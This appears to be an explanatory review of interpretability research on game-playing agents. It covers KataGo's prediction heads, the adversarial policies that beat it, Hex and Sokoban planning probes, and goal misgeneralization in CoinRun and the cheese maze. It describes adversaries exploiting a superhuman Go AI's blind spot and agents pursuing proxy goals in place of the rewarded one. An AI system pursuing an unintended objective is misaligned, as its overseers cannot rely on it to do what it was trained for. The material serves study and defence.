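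Wu removed the ownership and score heads together, so we can't tell which helped more. Wu also didn't probe the version without the heads for ownership, which a network may need to estimate anyway to predict the winner. The same control is missing for the Doom agent.

### How to read the map

The values on the map run from −1, which means the opponent is certain to own the point, to 1, which means KataGo is certain to own it. If the point won't be shared, a value of t means that KataGo has a probability of (1 + t)/2 of owning it, so 0.8 means 90%. A value near 0 can mean either that the two players are equally likely to own the point or that they are certain to share it. The sum of all the values is KataGo's expected lead before White's extra points.

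The ownership map can help explain a win probability. Suppose KataGo gives two positions a 50% chance. In one, nearly every point is close to 1 or −1 and only a few points along the borders are undecided, so someone reviewing the game should study the border moves. In the other, a group of 40 stones has values near 0, so the game depends on whether the opponent captures it, and the reviewer should study how to save the group.

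But the map treats every point separately, so it can look the same in two positions with different chances of winning. Suppose a player has two groups with values near 0 and will win if at least one survives. The player's chance of winning is 50% if the groups survive or die together, and 100% if the opponent can always capture one but never both.

The training targets come from self-play, so the ownership map predicts who will own each point if both sides play like KataGo. A group that looks safe on the map may not be safe when an amateur has to defend it.

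### Which predictions affect KataGo's moves

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, a paper first released in 2022, write that the outputs of the auxiliary heads are "not used for actual game play". That is true of the head for the opponent's next move, but not of the predicted score. Wu's search maximises the expected value of this quantity:

utility = result + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

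The result is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, x is the final score difference and b is the width of the board. The search sets x₀ to the score the network predicts for the current position, and estimates the second term from the mean and spread of the predicted scores in later positions. In KataGo's main training run, c was 0.5 and later 0.4.

With c at 0.4 on a full-size board, a score 10 points better than x₀ adds 0.12 to the utility, as much as a 6-percentage-point rise in the chance of winning. Another 10 points would add only 0.08, so large but unlikely gains have less influence on the search.

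KataGo's author, posting as lightvector, wrote in the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?* that even if KataGo displayed a different score estimate, the older one would remain in the utility formula that guides its search. That formula explicitly rewards points as well as wins, so we don't need a probe to learn that the search pursues both.

Wu describes no such role for the ownership map, and the manual page for KataGo's *Analysis Engine* lists it as an optional output. Changing the map's values would therefore probably not change KataGo's move, though changing the shared features from which the network computes the map might well.

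### A 99% chance of winning, one move before the capture

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights. Training it took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. With 10 million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

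The adversary is a poor player, and a novice on the research team beat it. It wins by leading KataGo into positions that KataGo's network evaluates badly. In these positions, KataGo has a large group of stones in a closed ring, and the adversary gradually surrounds it. Wang and colleagues think even someone who has played for only a few months might find the moves that save the group.

For most of such a game, the value head typically gives KataGo a greater than 99% chance of winning. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the opponent captures the ring.

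More search helps somewhat. A Go expert on the team picked ten positions in which KataGo had its last chance to save the game. With 1,600 simulations KataGo chose a losing move in all ten, and with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. But in five positions from games against a KataGo that used a million simulations per move, even a billion simulations weren't enough to find a winning move. The search uses the network to evaluate positions, so it repeats the network's mistake until it goes deep enough to reach the capture.

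### Would the ownership map have given a warning?

Losing the ring decides the game, so an ownership map consistent with the value head would have shown the ring as safe. However, the outputs of different heads can conflict, as those of Leela's policy and value heads did in the forgotten chess puzzles. Wang and colleagues studied KataGo's win estimates and activations in the ring positions, but not its ownership map. The networks and many of the games are public, so researchers could easily compute the map after every move and check whether the ring's values fall before the win estimate does.

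Wang and colleagues do report the predicted score for a different weakness. An earlier adversary beat a version of KataGo that played without search by getting it to pass too soon, which let the adversary end the game by passing as well. KataGo lost 247 of 250 games. After KataGo's last move, the value head put its chance of winning above 99.5% in every game. The network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but KataGo was one move away from losing by an average of 86. The two predictions agreed, and the predicted score was wrong by about 220 points on average, on a board with 361 intersections.

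This can happen because the heads share almost all of their layers. If those layers encode a lost position the same way as a won one, every head receives the same misleading input. The score and win probability show what the network estimates, but their agreement isn't independent evidence that either estimate is correct.

A separate network can provide a better check. The adversary's network predicted the score of these games with a typical error of about 2 points, compared with 223 for KataGo's. The adversary's network was smaller, but it had trained on games of exactly this kind. The positions therefore contained enough information for a good prediction, and KataGo's network failed to extract it.

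### What causes the error

KataGo's developer suggested that convolutional layers learn a local method for telling whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The researchers estimate that the program plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 simulations per move. With twice as many, the program still lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary that used the same kind of ring.

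Convolutional layers therefore aren't necessary for the weakness, though a much deeper transformer might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because the network only faces an opponent that makes the same mistakes. If so, the ownership targets could reinforce the error. When neither side's network detects that a ring is in danger, neither side attacks it, so the ring survives and is labeled as safe based on the final board.

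Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside the network. They compared pairs of positions that differ by one or two stones, so that the ring is closed in one and broken in the other. The change has almost no effect on the score and doesn't affect the best moves, yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two positions very differently. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 feature maps changed across the whole board. They did not change in a control pair where the ring was broken in both positions. When the researchers compared KataGo with a later version that had trained on ring positions, the same feature maps stood out.

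The error may begin earlier, since the two versions already differ noticeably by around layer 21. Wang and colleagues suggest that interventions could target these feature maps. Such interventions could also test whether the feature maps cause the error.

### Attempts to fix it

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of self-play games from ring positions. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. After more training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that used 4,096 simulations per move.

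Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and also tried a stronger defence. In nine rounds, they trained an adversary to beat KataGo and then trained KataGo to beat that adversary. The table shows how often new adversaries won, with the vision transformer for comparison:

| Defence | Simulations per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
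| The same with more positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These defences made KataGo harder to beat, but it remained vulnerable. After the nine rounds, an adversary trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program won 81% of games when that program ran 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when it ran 4,096.

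All these adversaries still used rings, which varied in size, location and the stones inside. People find the variations about equally easy to defend against. The defended network beat every adversary from the earlier rounds but still lost to new ones, so Tseng and colleagues conclude that what it learned about one variation doesn't carry over smoothly to the next. An ownership map could likewise be accurate for every ring position that the developer had added to training and still be wrong about the next variation.

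## Hex and Sokoban: testing whether a decoded concept is used

KataGo's search formula specifies which of the network's predictions affect its moves. No such formula shows whether an agent uses a concept that a probe finds in its network, so researchers have tested this with experiments. One team gave an agent positions in the board game Hex that it could win only by using such concepts. Others altered the activations of agents that play the puzzle Sokoban.

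### Bridges, ladders and dead cells

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells. Pieces never move or leave the board. Black wins by connecting the top edge to the bottom with an unbroken chain of pieces, White wins by connecting the left edge to the right, and a game can't end in a tie.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied nine patterns from guides for human players, including these three:

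- Bridge: two pieces of the same colour don't touch, but they share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player fills the other, so the pieces are as good as connected.
- Ladder escape: the attacker advances along an edge while the defender blocks every step. If the attacker already has a piece further along, reaching it creates two ways to connect, and the defender can block only one.
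- Dead cell: an empty cell that can't affect the result, whoever fills it. Filling one wastes a move.

Another researcher had trained and released the agent, an AlphaZero-style program for a 9-by-9 board. Like the chess program, it combines a network with a tree search.

For each pattern, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards. Some contained the pattern in a random place among random enemy pieces. In the others, they scattered the pattern's pieces across the board so that a probe couldn't succeed just by counting pieces. They fitted a linear probe at each of the network's eight layers.

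As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way and fitted new probes to the network's activations on these scrambled boards. A scrambled board contains the same information as the original, but its patterns mean nothing in Hex. The difference in accuracy between the two probes, called selectivity, measures how much the network's processing of Hex positions helps the original probe. If the original probe is right 95% of the time on normal boards and the new one is right 75% of the time on scrambled boards, the selectivity is 20 points.

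Selectivity was high for most of the patterns but low for ladders. Ladders occur along the edges, where fewer arrangements are possible, so a probe can learn to recognise them even on scrambled boards. Their low selectivity therefore doesn't mean that the network encoded them badly.

Probes worked best in the final layers when a pattern was connected to the player's edges, so that completing it would win the game, and in the middle layers when the same pattern stood alone. Lovering and colleagues suggest that patterns relevant to the next move may need to be close to the output, or that recognising a winning connection may take more layers.

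### Positions that the agent wins only by using the pattern

To test whether the agent uses a concept, Lovering and colleagues built 100 positions for each pattern that helps its owner. In a bridge test, Black's bridge is connected to both of Black's edges, and White will win if its own chain breaks through. White fills one of the bridge's two shared cells. Black wins by filling the other and loses by playing anywhere else.

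The positions have to be this severe because the agent learned only to win, not to win quickly. In one endgame where Black already had a certain win, the agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. An agent that ignores a bridge in such a position may still recognise it but not need to use it right away. When the researchers removed White's threat, the agent passed fewer tests.

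By the end of training, the agent could use all seven helpful patterns to win. It began to improve on the tests about halfway through training. The full program with search improved before the network's policy head did, and test results generally improved before probe accuracy. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds how to handle a pattern, and the network then learns to encode the pattern by imitating the search. The order is uncertain because they dated each improvement to when the measure had risen 5% above its starting value, and a 5% rise in test results may not be comparable to one in probe accuracy.

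If the reported order is right, the agent played the correct moves before probes could find the pattern in its network. This is possible because a tree search can find the reply to an attack on a bridge by trying moves until one works. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the agent used the encoding the probes found.

Dead cells, where a move is wasted, showed a different mismatch between what probes detected and how the agent played. Probes could detect these patterns, though less well than the helpful ones, but the trained agent still made useless moves in 25% of the tests. A likely reason is that, during training, a wasted move didn't change the result once the game was already decided.

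Lovering and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in their tests of helpful patterns. The opponent is always about to complete a winning chain, so an agent might pass through a general habit of interrupting such chains. Results differed somewhat between patterns, which suggests that the pattern matters too. The researchers also did not change the network's activations, so they could not show that failing to recognise a pattern causes the agent to misplay it.

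### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets on a fully visible 8-by-8 grid.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* examined a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) agent. The agent is model-free, meaning it has no learned simulator, and it has no built-in search. Its three recurrent layers each store 32 numbers for every square of the board and update them with filters covering 3 by 3 squares. Before every move, the agent makes three passes, called ticks, through all three layers. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3% of new levels from the standard test set.

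The researchers count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They guessed that DRC would store such plans square by square, and defined two concepts:

- Agent direction: will the agent step onto this square again, and if so, from which direction will it come next?
- Box direction: will the agent push a box off this square again, and if so, which way will the next box go?

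Both concepts have five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could assign it only after each game.

They fitted linear probes to the agent's 32 activations at each square in one layer. By a rough calculation from the published scores, "never" is the right answer for box direction on about nine squares in ten, so accuracy would be misleading. The researchers used the average of the F1 scores for the five answers instead. The table gives this average, calculated from their separate scores, and compares it with probes on the raw board:

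| Concept | Squares the probe receives | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent direction | 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent direction | 3 by 3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box direction | 1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box direction | 3 by 3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is very weak because the contents of a single square don't determine where a box will go. The 3-by-3 baseline is a fairer comparison, but it still scores far below the probes on the agent. Giving those probes the neighbouring squares helps only a little, so the agent encodes each square's future mostly at that square.

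The agent had no auxiliary heads, so the encoding came from learning to solve puzzles for reward. The scores rose mainly early in training.

### How the plan takes shape

When the researchers drew the probe's predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Within the agent's first few moves, the routes often formed a complete solution. Some routes had errors, such as a missing arrow in the middle, but the agent nearly always corrected them later.

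The routes form over successive ticks, with some growing forward from a box and others growing backward from a target until they meet. Several routes can grow during the same tick. The researchers therefore compare the process to bidirectional search, a standard method that works from the start and the goal at the same time. If each end grows by one square per tick, a route of eight squares takes four ticks instead of eight. Sokoban suits this method because the player can see both the boxes and the targets.

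The agent also revises its routes. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor, where the box would have blocked the way to another box and target. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route around the corridor. In another level, it planned to push two boxes to the same target. One could reach no other target, and the agent redirected the other box.

The researchers also tested unusual levels, including some without the agent. Arrows still connected boxes to targets in these levels, although in some the plan later vanished for no known reason. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the agent found another route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent sometimes switched to it and sometimes kept to the old route. These are all selected examples, so they show what the agent can do but not how often it does it.

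### Writing a different plan into the agent

Arrows that match the agent's later moves could still be a by-product, like a forecast from OpenAI Five's memory. To test whether the agent follows them, the researchers wrote different arrows into its activations. A probe has a list of 32 weights for each answer, and adding these weights to a square's 32 activations makes the probe favour that answer:

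new activations = old activations + probe weights for the chosen answer

They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and another 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without interference, the agent took the shorter way. The intervention had two parts:

1. At every step, write "never" onto squares along the short way.
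2. Write the direction that starts the long way onto its first square, until the agent steps there or pushes the box off it.

An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long way. As a control, the researchers repeated everything with weights from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size:

| Layer changed | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
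|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

When the change was made in the third layer, the agent followed the altered plan nearly every time for its own path and four times out of five for a box's path. Probes applied after the change also decoded a plan to take the longer route, so the change seems to have altered the whole plan and not just the next step.

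The random changes succeeded surprisingly often. For the agent's path, their success rates had a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points across five probes, so some random changes must have worked in most levels. The agent had only two ways to go, so almost any disturbance on the short one might send it down the other. When the researchers left the short way alone and wrote only the new direction, success fell, much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. The researchers suggest that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding squares marked "never".

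Another experiment is harder to explain as a disturbance because the intervention made the agent play better. The experiment used 200 levels in which one box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target seals the corridor, and the agent made this mistake in every level. The researchers then wrote one arrow into the entrance square, as if the agent already planned to walk through it, or one arrow into the first box's square, pointing out of the way. The agent then solved levels it had failed.

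Simply delaying the first push might also help, since the agent solves most of these levels if it has time to compute before moving. Random probes control for this because they could delay the agent too. In the second layer, the arrow for the agent's path was highly successful, while the arrow for the box did no better than random. In the third layer, the box arrow worked much better than the path arrow. The researchers suspect that the agent detects conflicts between its routes in or just after the second layer, so a path arrow in the third layer comes too late to trigger a correction.

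### What the agent does with extra time

DRC agents solve more levels if researchers make them stand still for a few steps at the start, which gives them more ticks before their first move. If the arrows decoded from the agent are its plan, they should improve during this time. Over five such steps, or 15 ticks, the arrows steadily became better predictions of what the agent later did.

The researchers also compared versions of the agent from the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could decode the two concepts, the more additional levels the agent solved when it had extra time. This is weak evidence of a connection, because many abilities improve together early in training.

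They also varied the length of the corridor in levels like those above. With a corridor of two squares, the agent solved at least half the levels without extra time. With 10 squares it needed two steps of waiting, and with 14 it needed three. In the decoded plans, the route grows backward from the far end, and the agent gives up the bad push only once the route reaches the entrance, so longer corridors require more waiting.

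Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the agent also gives itself extra time to plan by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step slightly reduces its reward. Most of the 13,702 cycles they collected began in the first five steps of a level. On hard levels, the decoded plan had an F1 score of 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at comparable moments outside cycles. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them.

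When the researchers made the agent wait six steps before moving, about three-quarters of the early cycles disappeared. When they replaced cycles with the same number of waiting steps, the agent followed the route it would have taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The walking was therefore mostly unnecessary, and the agent seems to have needed the computing time.

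### A second agent on harder levels

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC agent, which receives a picture of the board instead of symbols. They agree with *Interpreting Emergent Planning* that the agent encodes a plan for the boxes and acts on it. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86% and predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. The two papers are not completely independent, because they share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso.

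Their interventions were a more demanding test. The levels came from a standard set of hard puzzles, and the researchers tried to change single moves at about 24,000 points in the games. They made the smallest change to the activations h that would raise the probe's score for the new direction to a chosen level α:

new h = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / |p|²

Here p is the probe's list of weights for that direction. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

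| Probe | Agent made the intended move | At least one of the alternatives worked |
|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 7.1% | 20.7% |

Some of the intended moves were terrible. The agent often refused to push a box against a wall if it would later have to get the box away from that wall. The researchers therefore tried every alternative direction and, in the second column of figures, counted a success if any worked. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually made a better plan and followed that instead.

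The result for the agent's own direction looks very different from the 90–99% in the handcrafted levels. Those levels had two complete paths, and the researchers changed several squares at once. Here they changed one square in a difficult puzzle, and the rest of the plan still followed the original direction. The agent was also often pushing a box, and then the plan for the box determines its next move. So an intervention can fail even when the agent uses the information.

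### From probes to single channels

The direction a probe finds may also be the wrong one to change. Suppose the agent pushes left when activation a is high, and activation b merely tends to be high at the same time. If b is less noisy, the best probe might be 0.1a + 0.9b. The smallest change that raises its output from 0 to 1 adds 0.12 to a and 1.10 to b. This changes the probe's prediction to "left" but barely changes the activation that controls the push.

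In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) argue that this happened with the earlier probes. They looked directly at the agent's channels. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers mapped across the whole board. They labelled 59 of the 96 channels in the three layers as path channels, which are active on squares where a box or the agent will move in a particular direction.

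They then changed these channels by hand and compared the results with the best-case scores of the probes:

| What the researchers changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-direction probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent-direction probe | 20.7% |

The channels are clearly better for the agent's movements, but for boxes the difference is within the margins of error, so the box probe had already found most of what matters. Taufeeque and colleagues also report 99.7% for channels that encode only the next action, but these feed the output almost directly, so changing them shows how the agent carries out a decision rather than how it plans.

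In another test, the researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute it from the current picture. This removes the memory of a plan while leaving most immediate processing intact. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. To allow for the difference in number, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%.

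Because the plan sits in individual channels, the researchers could read much of the planning method from the weights that connect them:

1. Weights that process the picture activate path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Other weights copy this activity to the next square, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weaker weights let a route turn a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and removes dead ends.
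4. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

They tested parts of this account by changing the weights. In a level with two equally good routes, the agent normally settles on one within a couple of steps. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. When they made the copying weights 1.4 times as strong, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls.

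These weights contain part of a world model, meaning a model of how the board changes. They represent that a box pushed right moves one square right and that it can't enter a wall. The agent learned this from reward, without any loss for predicting the next state. But the researchers describe what they found as only some components of a world model, and they couldn't interpret 21 of the channels.

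### Is it search, and does it have a goal?

The papers differ on whether the agent searches. *Interpreting Emergent Planning* describes a search that evaluates its plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. They had failed to find an encoding of each plan's value, and the levels where the agent needed more thinking time weren't the ones where a standard search algorithm has to examine more positions. But in later work, they found competing routes and a mechanism that chooses between them.

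However, that mechanism doesn't compare the routes' expected rewards. Each step reduces the agent's reward, so a longer route should have a lower value, but activity in the path channels doesn't depend on route length. The agent usually prefers shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner and then suppress the alternatives. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent choose the longer of two paths.

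Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless call the path channels a learned value function and the agent a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Whether it qualifies as one depends on how much evaluation the definition requires. The evidence does show that the agent's planning is organised around connecting boxes to targets, and that this criterion differs from the reward because it omits the penalty for each step. The difference is harmless in these levels because the route that connects first is generally also the shortest.

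### How far the results extend

Sokoban is unusually convenient for this work because the agent can see everything, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, and a plan can be drawn as arrows on a grid. In Dota 2, a plan to attack a tower would have to allow for hidden enemies and four teammates, and nobody knows how the LSTM would represent it.

DRC's design also helped. Each layer has the same layout as the board, so researchers knew where to look for the plan for each square. The Hex agent's network received the board as one long list and had to learn which cells are neighbours, which it did only in the second half of training.

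Both Sokoban teams also found signs of plans in a ResNet, a convolutional network without recurrent memory. *Interpreting Emergent Planning* reports preliminary probe results from a small version of Pac-Man. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and connections in four more DRC agents trained from different starting weights. It is not yet known whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an environment that suits its design less well.

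The probes also depended on the researchers correctly guessing which concepts to look for. The box concept covers only the next push from each square, but two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The later study found separate channels that hold the second push until the first is finished. A probe for the next push could not have revealed these channels, however accurate it was, and an intervention based on that probe would have tested only the part of the plan that the probe covered.

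## CoinRun and the cheese maze: reading what an agent pursues

In the Sokoban experiments, pushing boxes onto targets earned reward in both training and testing, so researchers didn't need to ask whether the agent was pursuing something else. Other experiments used the platform game CoinRun and a maze containing a piece of cheese to separate the rewarded outcome from what accompanied it in training.

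### Three things called a goal

The word "goal" can refer to:

- The reward used in training. In CoinRun this is a bonus for touching a coin. The evolved reward table in Capture the Flag also describes a goal in this sense.
- The value the agent predicts, meaning the situations its value function rates highly. The concept weights fitted to AlphaZero's value head describe this.
- The outcome that the agent's behaviour steers towards, which it keeps bringing about when the situation changes.

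In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call the training reward the intended objective, and the reward that an agent appears to optimise in new situations its behavioural objective. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent still acts capably in a new situation but earns little reward because it pursues a different objective. A CoinRun agent that falls into the first pit has lost its capability, so its failure is not goal misgeneralization.

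To make this precise, they compare two explanations of a path τ. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some reward function R, and the other treats it as a device d, a simple rule that links observations to actions:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · p(R)  and  p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · p(d)

A policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward but the agent explanation makes its paths more probable than the device explanation does. Langosco and colleagues tested this on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. When paths led to the goal's old location after it had moved, the negative log probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so the agent explanation made a typical path e^15.9, or about 8 million, times more probable. The device explanation fit slightly better when paths mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex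 environments, so in CoinRun the researchers judged the behaviour directly.

This definition depends only on behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) state in *Goal Misgeneralization* that their own definition doesn't require an internal representation of the goal.

### When the coin moved

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and other hazards to reach a coin, which ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

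In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. But the coin often lies on the way to the right-hand end, and a policy that chose randomly among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The trained agent also avoids hazards better, which could explain the 3.6-percentage-point difference.

A better comparison tests the same agent with the coin made invisible. Shah and colleagues found that this agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it completely would have, so the coin may have had some influence.

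When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, goal misgeneralization became much less common. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last 20% of each level, and their agent learned to collect coins anywhere. The original agents could have learned to pursue the coin, but their training never required it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralization.

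Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity after training. Their company's proprietary algorithm compared new, unrewarded levels with the original ones and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the coin reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

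The substitute goal can also be something other than a place. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. In a third game, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they didn't need.

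### Where value and behaviour part

Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent's value function. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference.

They then made the end wall permeable. The value estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an agent that sought the highest value would have stopped there. The real agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. Each sense of "goal" therefore has a different answer:

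| Sense of goal | In CoinRun |
|---|---|
| Reward used in training | Touch the coin |
| Highest predicted value | Stand just left of the end wall |
| What behaviour steers towards | Keep moving right |

The value function and the policy can be mismatched because the value function helps to train the policy, but the policy doesn't use it to choose actions. In the original levels the mismatch did no harm, since a solid wall stopped the agent and the coin ended the level.

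### Reading and editing a CoinRun network

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had earlier studied a network trained on ordinary CoinRun. The network failed only about one level in 200. The coin was the only source of reward, so the value function estimated the agent's chance of finishing the level, with a small discount for time.

To find out which objects affected this estimate, they used a method called integrated gradients on one of the network's middle layers. It raises all the layer's activations gradually from zero to their actual levels and tracks how the value estimate V responds:

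contribution of activation i = aᵢ × average of ∂V/∂aᵢ along the way

The contributions add up to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate with all activations set to zero. Hilton and colleagues then grouped the contributions by the kind of object the activations responded to. Coins usually raised the estimate, while buzzsaws and enemies usually lowered it.

This explained some odd errors. The estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved shape in the background for a coin. Another time it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the player's character for a buzzsaw.

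To test their account, the researchers edited the network's weights so that later layers ignored the direction in the activations that represented a particular hazard. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures:

| Version | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
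| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mainly increased the type of failure it targeted. (Enemies can change direction, which may explain the rise in the last column.) But the buzzsaw edit caused only about 39% as many extra failures as making the buzzsaws invisible did, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

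These edits support the account of the hazards, but Hilton and colleagues report no such edit for the coin. The coin and the long wall behind it also always appeared together in their levels. As they point out, if the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view, the network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both networks would give the same estimates in training, but the coin would look three times as important in the second. When other researchers later moved the coin, this agent also ran past it.

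### An agent that sometimes goes for the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. When the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They trained other networks with the cheese placed randomly in a larger area around the corner.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested the network trained with cheese in the top-right 5-by-5 area on 5,239 new mazes where the route to the cheese branched off from the route to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Cheese on a separate branch is hard to reach by accident, so these successes show that the agent pursued the cheese more often than the CoinRun agent pursued the coin. Networks trained with cheese in a 1-by-1 or 2-by-2 area didn't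 pursue cheese outside the 5-by-5 area at all.

The researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, using three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the straight line from the cheese to the branching square, and the number of steps between the cheese and that square. The agent was more likely to reach the cheese when these distances were short.

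An efficient route-finder would respond only to the number of steps, because it can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues therefore interpret the effect of the straight-line distance from the cheese to the branching square as a sign that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit. The evidence for this is thin, because removing that distance lowered accuracy only to 81.7%, whereas removing the distance from the cheese to the corner lowered it to 75.9%.

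### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around a maze and looked at how the maps changed. In 11 channels, the active spot moved with the cheese.

They then replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes. This changed the agent's preferred action at the branching square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The second figure should have been close to zero if the channels encoded only the cheese's position.

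Averaged over all the squares in 30 mazes, the difference was smaller. The agent's action probabilities changed by 1.26% when the activations came from mazes with cheese in random places, and by 0.88% when they came from mazes with cheese in the same place. With 11 other channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. This measure may understate the channels' importance, because at many squares the best move is the same wherever the cheese is.

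The most striking intervention changed a single activation out of 32,768. Mini and colleagues set one point in one of the cheese channels to a high value, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze, ignoring the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they took the direct path to each target square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of its n steps:

path score = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

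In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, changing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and changing all 11 gave 0.695. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means only a 1.3% chance of walking the path without a detour, and 0.695 means 2.6%. The measure is strict, since an agent that hesitates or takes a wrong turn may still arrive.

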